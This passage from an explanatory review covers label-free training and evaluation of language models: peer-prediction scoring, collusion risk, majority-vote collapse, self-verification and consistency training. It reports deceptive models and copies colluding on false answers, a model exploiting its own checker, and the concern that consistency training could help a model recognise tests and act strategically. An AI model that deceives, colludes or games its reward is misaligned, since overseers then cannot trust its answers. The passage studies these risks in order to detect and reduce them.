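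The theorem doesn't cover the last row of the table, because it treats the experts as players who earn more for accurate probabilities. Such an expert would soon learn to expect "five", and the score would drop to zero. But the experts in the experiments were fixed models, so the theorem doesn't rule out a higher reward for coordinating on an empty answer.

The assumption of shared beliefs is also unrealistic, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. Their Theorem 2 relaxes it if there are enough participants, n, and experts, m:

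m, n ≥ (16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) · log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |𝒜|/δ)

I₀ limits how much one answer can reveal about another, L₀ limits how far prior beliefs can differ, and |𝒜| is the number of possible answers. With enough participants and experts, there is a probability of 1 − δ that no participant can gain more than ε by being dishonest. If I₀ + L₀ = 2, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a question with four possible answers requires about 1,500 participants and as many experts. Free text of up to about 1,000 characters requires over a million of each. The training experiment used four participants and one expert, so this guarantee doesn't apply to its results.

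Training on peer prediction scores has produced fairly strong results. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, each pairing a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert model used in the scoring had only 135 million parameters. Training on the direct verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well. The answers in the pairs came from four copies of Llama, only one of which was told to deceive, so there were usually honest answers that could score highest.

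Peer prediction also tended to distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones better when the expert was weaker relative to the participants, which the researchers call inverse scaling. It still worked with participants more than 100 times the expert's size, whereas direct judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. The proposed explanation is that a strong expert can work out the answer alone, so the source's answer barely changes its predictions. A weak expert has to rely on the source, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more and lowers the source's score.

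The pattern is uneven. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the honest version outscored the deceptive one on 79% of questions with a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, 44% with a 3-billion-parameter expert and 74% with a 7-billion-parameter expert. Average scores correlated with accuracy across mathematical topics (0.80), but the correlation was negative for general knowledge (−0.56). Even in theory, the method rewards participants for reporting what they believe, so it would not correct a mistake they all share.

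### When the participants agree on a false answer

The theorems cover one participant becoming dishonest alone, not several doing so together. Qiu and colleagues tested groups of four Llama models with one, two or three deceptive members. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored worse than honest ones when one model was deceptive, but better when two or three were.

The results were more reassuring with a much weaker expert, which had 0.36 billion parameters. A participant generally scored higher by being honest, even when most of the others were deceptive. But when three of the four participants were deceptive, comparisons of the honest and deceptive models' actual scores gave mixed results. In other tests, the method worked with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models, with participants from different model families, and on a model that had learned to mislead people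 through training on ratings, without being told to deceive. These tests suggest that the method doesn't simply reward similarity to an honest majority.

Coordination is a particular risk among copies of one model because they can agree without communicating. When every copy gives the same false answer to a question, peer prediction penalizes it only if some participant answers differently or the expert's probabilities expose it. Qiu and colleagues describe protection against collusion as an unsolved problem.

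## What outside judgment do these methods still need?

These methods still need people or golden labels to define the task, set up the training, decide when to stop it and check whether it worked. They remove the work of judging every training example. Yang and colleagues describe this shift as a ladder with five levels. At the first level, people judge individual outputs, and at the second they build a reusable evaluator. At the third, rewards no longer depend on human evaluation. At the fourth, models also produce their own tasks, and at the fifth, the model, rewards and tasks develop together. Even at the fifth level, people supply objectives, initial data, tools and independent audits.

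### Where outside judgment enters

| Choice | What people or labels contribute | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the task | A description of the concept | A different prompt raised CCS's accuracy on one set of claims from 66% to 76% |
| Rule for conflicting answers | A judgment about which labels contradict each other | Without the rule, ICM almost always gave every Alpaca claim the same label |
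| Choice and balance of examples | Questions the model can answer, with right and wrong claims | CCS did much worse on GSM8K when every training solution was correct |
| Side of a probe that means "true" | A few known answers | The wrong choice turns 71% accuracy into 29% |
| Layer and settings | The accuracy of each option | The best layer for CCS can be far better than the others |
| When to stop | Accuracy during training | One model fell from 44% to 2% while its reward kept rising |
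| Benchmark | An answer key | On TruthfulQA, the key also shaped ICM's consistency rule and may have inflated its score |

Some of these outside contributions are very small. If a probe sorts questions with 71% accuracy, the average for CCS, a developer who checks nine known answers and picks the side that agrees with most of them will choose correctly about 91% of the time. A rule such as "two different answers can't both be true" takes one sentence to write and covers thousands of claims. Some settings, such as α in Wen and colleagues' ICM, can be chosen without labels.

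Reinforcement learning is more sensitive to its settings. When He and colleagues split each batch of 64 problems into 64 separate updates, majority-vote training collapsed within 20 steps. One update per batch was the most stable. They could tell which setting was better because they had ground-truth labels. A developer without them would probably have seen the reward rise in both cases.

### Why stopping is the hardest choice

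Developers make most of the other choices before training, but to stop at the right time they need to know how accuracy is changing during training. They can't learn this from the reward. In the runs by He and colleagues, agreement rose whether or not accuracy collapsed.

In *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?*, Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026) tested five label-free rewards, and every run eventually collapsed. They therefore stopped each run when its validation accuracy peaked and reported that checkpoint's results. If accuracy fell from the start, they recorded the run as a collapse and gave no figures for it. This happened with every label-free reward on Llama 3.1 8B.

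Their most successful reward simply favours short solutions:

r(y) = −T / T_max

Here T is the number of tokens in the solution and T_max is the limit. The formula contains no measure of correctness, confidence or agreement, yet training with it raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 41.0% to 63.1%. Training with golden labels raised it to 62.6%. The starting score is unusually low for this model, so the model may often have reached the token limit before giving an answer.

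The reward is highest for a solution with almost no text, so training for long enough would destroy the model's reasoning. The validation labels let the researchers stop training while shorter solutions were still better. *When Self-Belief Misleads* also defines its goal as the accuracy of the best checkpoint, which assumes that someone can identify that checkpoint.

Finding a reasonable stopping point takes few labels. Shafayat and colleagues found one with about 170. If the model answers each of 170 problems once, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about four percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a collapse in accuracy but not to find its exact peak.

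### Can a label-free indicator replace the labels?

The Model Collapse Step, the time until collapse that He and colleagues use to compare models, depends on reward accuracy, which is the share of solutions for which the majority-vote reward equals the true reward. Suppose a model writes eight solutions to the pencil problem. Three say "four", two say "five", which is correct, and three give other wrong answers, all different. "Four" wins the vote, so the "four" solutions are wrongly rewarded and the "five" solutions wrongly get 0. Only the other three get the correct reward, also 0, so reward accuracy is 3/8. Once all eight solutions say "four", reward accuracy is 0.

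This calculation uses the correct answer at every step. The seven models took between 14 and 195 steps to collapse under settings meant to speed it up.

A developer could instead count how often different problems receive the same final answer. This needs no labels and would reveal a model that answers "1" to everything, but only after the collapse had begun. It would miss a model whose wrong answers varied from problem to problem.

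Developers can use other indicators to estimate the risk of collapse before training. Ding found that collapse in a small Transformer became more likely with more training problems and with higher entropy in the starting model, and developers can measure both without labels. In Ding's theory, the number of problems at which collapse sets in is roughly proportional to 1/λ², where λ is the strength of the parameter that moves all the answers together. But nobody has measured λ for a large language model, and developers can use the theory only to judge whether a dataset is risky, not to decide when to stop training.

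Zhang and colleagues propose using token entropy to diagnose whether a training run is succeeding. They sort tokens into three groups by how their average entropy changes during training. Tokens such as "+" and "by" have low entropy, "So" and "Therefore" have medium entropy, and "perhaps" and "maybe" have high entropy. At each step, the groups' average entropies give a point in three-dimensional space. In successful runs the points stayed close to a smooth surface, while in failed runs they wandered. Computing the points takes no labels, but the researchers needed accuracy figures to learn which pattern meant success. Someone would still have to test whether the pattern holds on new models and appears early enough to be useful.

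The flip rate has another limitation, since it falls whether the answer that becomes dominant is right or wrong.

### Writing principles instead of labels

Wen and colleagues expect people to stay involved when developers use ICM for alignment. They suggest combining it with constitutional AI, in which people write principles and a model judges outputs by them. ICM would label which of two responses better follows a principle. Developers would train a reward model on those labels and use it to train the assistant. People would also check that the model interprets the principle as they intended, possibly with help from other models.

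Under this proposal, people no longer label individual comparisons, but they still have to choose the principles and check how the model interprets them. Checking the interpretation is harder. Suppose one principle is that the assistant should not help users deceive others. The model might take this to rule out any false statement, including those in fiction. The intended and mistaken interpretations would give the same labels to most comparisons, and both could be easy to predict from examples. A person would have to look for a request where the labels differ, such as one for a detective story with a lying suspect.

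Checking a random sample of labels gives only limited assurance. If people check 100 labels and agree with all of them, the error rate is probably below 3%, because at a 3% error rate the chance of finding no errors would be only about 5% (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Errors could still be common among rare kinds of request. The calculation also assumes that people can judge the labels correctly, which is doubtful for the difficult tasks that motivated the method.

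The assistant experiments tested only part of the proposal, because they used one broad standard and did not compare different principles.

### External rewards without human labels

Some rewards require no human labels but still come from outside the model:

| Source | How it produces a reward | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Running code | A program executes the model's code and checks the results | What the code should do |
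| Proof checker | Lean accepts or rejects a formal proof | Whether the formal statement matches the intended problem |
| Numerical check | A program evaluates a proposed integral at sampled points | What counts as a correct solution |
| Existing text | The model earns a reward for predicting the next token | Which text to use |
| Another model | A separate model calculates how probable the response is | Which model to trust |

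He and colleagues point out that a compiler doesn't become less reliable as the model improves, whereas a majority vote changes with every update. This is an advantage, but a compiler can reliably run a check that is badly designed. A program can pass every test and still be wrong if the tests are incomplete. AlphaProof, a system that writes formal proofs, trained on millions of automatically translated mathematical problems. If a translation changes a problem's meaning, the checker can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

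Another model can score responses that no program can check. In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) reward a response according to its average log-probability under a separate model. This extends label-free training to open-ended instructions, where there is no final answer to vote on. They argue that the model being trained can't exploit the reward by agreeing with itself. But the scoring model may share its errors, and may also give repetitive text a high score.

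### When a model checks its own work

He and colleagues also tested whether a model could do the checking itself. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For the numbers 4, 6 and 25 and the target 94, one solution is 25 × 4 − 6. A player may need several attempts to find it but can check it with one multiplication and one subtraction.

In one experiment, two pretrained Qwen3 models trained on 4,000 puzzles. Each model wrote an expression, then a second prompt told it to check the expression and answer "True" or "False". That answer was the reward. Both models became more accurate than they did with an entropy reward. Around step 200, reward accuracy fell as the model learned to exploit its own checker, but then recovered and stayed above 50%. The share of correct solutions rose throughout.

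The reward probably lasted because the check depends on the content of the expression. A popular wrong answer earns the full reward under majority voting, but in Countdown it must still pass an arithmetic check that the model can usually do. This advantage was missing from Zhou's experiment, in which a model approved more and more of its own wrong GSM8K answers. Without written reasoning, judging those answers was not much easier than solving the problems.

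The result is encouraging, but the experiment covered only one kind of puzzle, and a reward accuracy just above 50% leaves many wrong rewards. He et al. class self-verification as an external reward, but the model supplies the verdict, so their argument about compilers doesn't apply. The wording of the check also mattered, so choosing a prompt that works is another use of outside judgment. The 1.7-billion-parameter pretrained model succeeded with only one of two prompts, while a version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both and went from above 60% accuracy to over 80%.

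Many tasks have no such check. Yang and colleagues mention creative writing, open-ended questions and complex interactions by AI agents. These can have several good outcomes, whose quality depends on people's preferences or on consequences that appear much later.

### How many trusted labels are enough?

Golden labels can do more than show when to stop, because developers can also mix them into training. *When Self-Belief Misleads* tests this on DAPO-17k with labels for 20% of the problems. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks:

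| Model | Before training | Majority votes | Votes and 20% random labels | Selected votes and 20% chosen labels | All golden labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 14.9% | 23.2% | 22.9% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.7% | 32.0% | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 25.4% | 36.5% | 35.5% | 43.6% | 44.6% |

Adding labels for randomly chosen problems made almost no difference, and training still collapsed. Training on those labelled problems alone, without the votes, worked better, so the wrong votes hurt training more than the right ones helped. Labels for carefully chosen problems closed between 55% and 88% of the performance gap between training on majority votes and training on golden labels. With labels for 40% of the problems, the smallest model performed as well as it did with full supervision.

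The method measures the value of a label by how much it would change the training signal:

gap = ‖A − Ã‖

A lists how far each solution's true reward lies above or below the average, in standard deviations, and Ã lists the same for the majority-vote rewards. Suppose five of eight solutions end in "four" and three end in "five", which is correct. A is then −0.77 for each "four" and +1.29 for each "five". Ã has the same values with opposite signs, and the gap between A and Ã is 5.7. If the other three solutions were also wrong, A would be 0 for all eight and the gap would be 2.8. If the majority were right, the gap would be 0. A label is therefore most valuable when the right answer appears in the sample but loses the vote.

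Computing the gap requires the right answer, so the method trains two small classifiers to estimate the gap from the model's activations, the split of the votes and the length of the solutions. The first picks out votes that are probably right, which the method keeps for training. The second estimates which of the remaining problems would benefit most from a label. The method discards the problems that neither classifier selects. Both classifiers learn from the labels already acquired, so the same labels improve the training and the selection.

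Other methods use even fewer labels. *TraPO* (2025) reports performance close to full supervision with 10% of the labels. It keeps an unlabelled problem if the model's pass rate on that problem changes during training in much the same way as its pass rate on labelled problems. *GeoMin* (2026) argues that this rule excludes too many useful problems, and also compares the model's internal representations. *DE-Venus* (2026) compared seven methods and found that the best one with 10% of the labels beat full supervision. Extra correct labels should not make a model worse, so the lead may come from a better selection of problems or from chance.

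For a dataset the size of DAPO-17k, 10% is about 1,700 labels and 20% is about 3,400. Using 170 labels to choose a stopping point therefore gives the most benefit per label. It prevents the worst outcome but leaves accuracy well below what training on golden labels achieves. Using ten or twenty times as many labels can recover much of the difference.

Labeling takes little effort in mathematics, where answer keys already exist. An expert might need days to label a difficult research question, or a label might be impossible to obtain.

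### Consistency as a main training target

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train models directly for consistency. Ordinary training judges each response separately, so it can miss faults that appear only when someone compares responses. For example, a sycophantic model changes its answer to suit the user's opinion, although each answer may look reasonable by itself. Pres and colleagues therefore add a term for consistency to the usual objective:

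L(θ) + λ · E[φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ)]

L is the ordinary objective for a model with parameters θ, and λ here sets the weight of consistency. The function φ is 0 if the responses y to related inputs x are consistent and −1 if they are not. To reduce sycophancy, the inputs could ask the same question but have the user state a different opinion in each, and φ would be 0 only if the answers had the same meaning.

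One objection is that this only shifts the difficulty to writing φ and collecting related inputs. Pres and colleagues reply that judging whether two responses agree is easier than producing consistent ones, and that language models can do the judging. Their reply is plausible for paraphrases, but less so for technical claims whose contradictions take expertise to notice.

A model that declined to answer every question would also satisfy φ, because it would never contradict itself, but it would be useless. Pres and colleagues accept this objection and advise against training on consistency alone. They suggest either combining consistency training with training on demonstrations or human feedback, or applying it afterwards with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the experiments on majority voting, a penalty of this kind barely delayed collapse, which favours the first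 option.

They also acknowledge that consistency could make a model too rigid for tasks that depend on context, and call this an open empirical question. They think a model that explains its behaviour consistently could be worth some loss of accuracy in high-stakes work. They cite an experiment by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made sycophancy worse.

The most serious objection is that a model trained to be consistent everywhere might develop a stable representation of itself, which could help it recognize tests and behave strategically. Pres and colleagues reply that deception becomes harder to sustain as the consistency requirements cover more situations, and that a model trained to describe its behaviour faithfully might report its own deception. Their reply depends on those descriptions being faithful, and they still consider separate tests for deception essential.

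Other researchers give consistency a smaller role. He et al. recommend rewards based on agreement or confidence for adapting a model to a small set of test questions, and external rewards for training at scale. Canavan et al. urge caution about unsupervised elicitation even when it does well on benchmarks. Wilson et al. found that majority votes can push training in nearly the right direction, but they needed golden labels to measure the right direction.

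Part of the disagreement comes from different goals. Pres and colleagues mainly want to remove contradictions, and in sycophancy the contradiction is itself the fault, whereas He and colleagues want more correct answers and use agreement only as a substitute for correctness. Calibration shows that removing contradictions can also depend on correctness. If a model says it will answer a question correctly 80% of the time, Pres and colleagues would compare that figure with its actual success rate over many attempts. They note that the model can't compute that rate itself, because someone has to know which answers were right.
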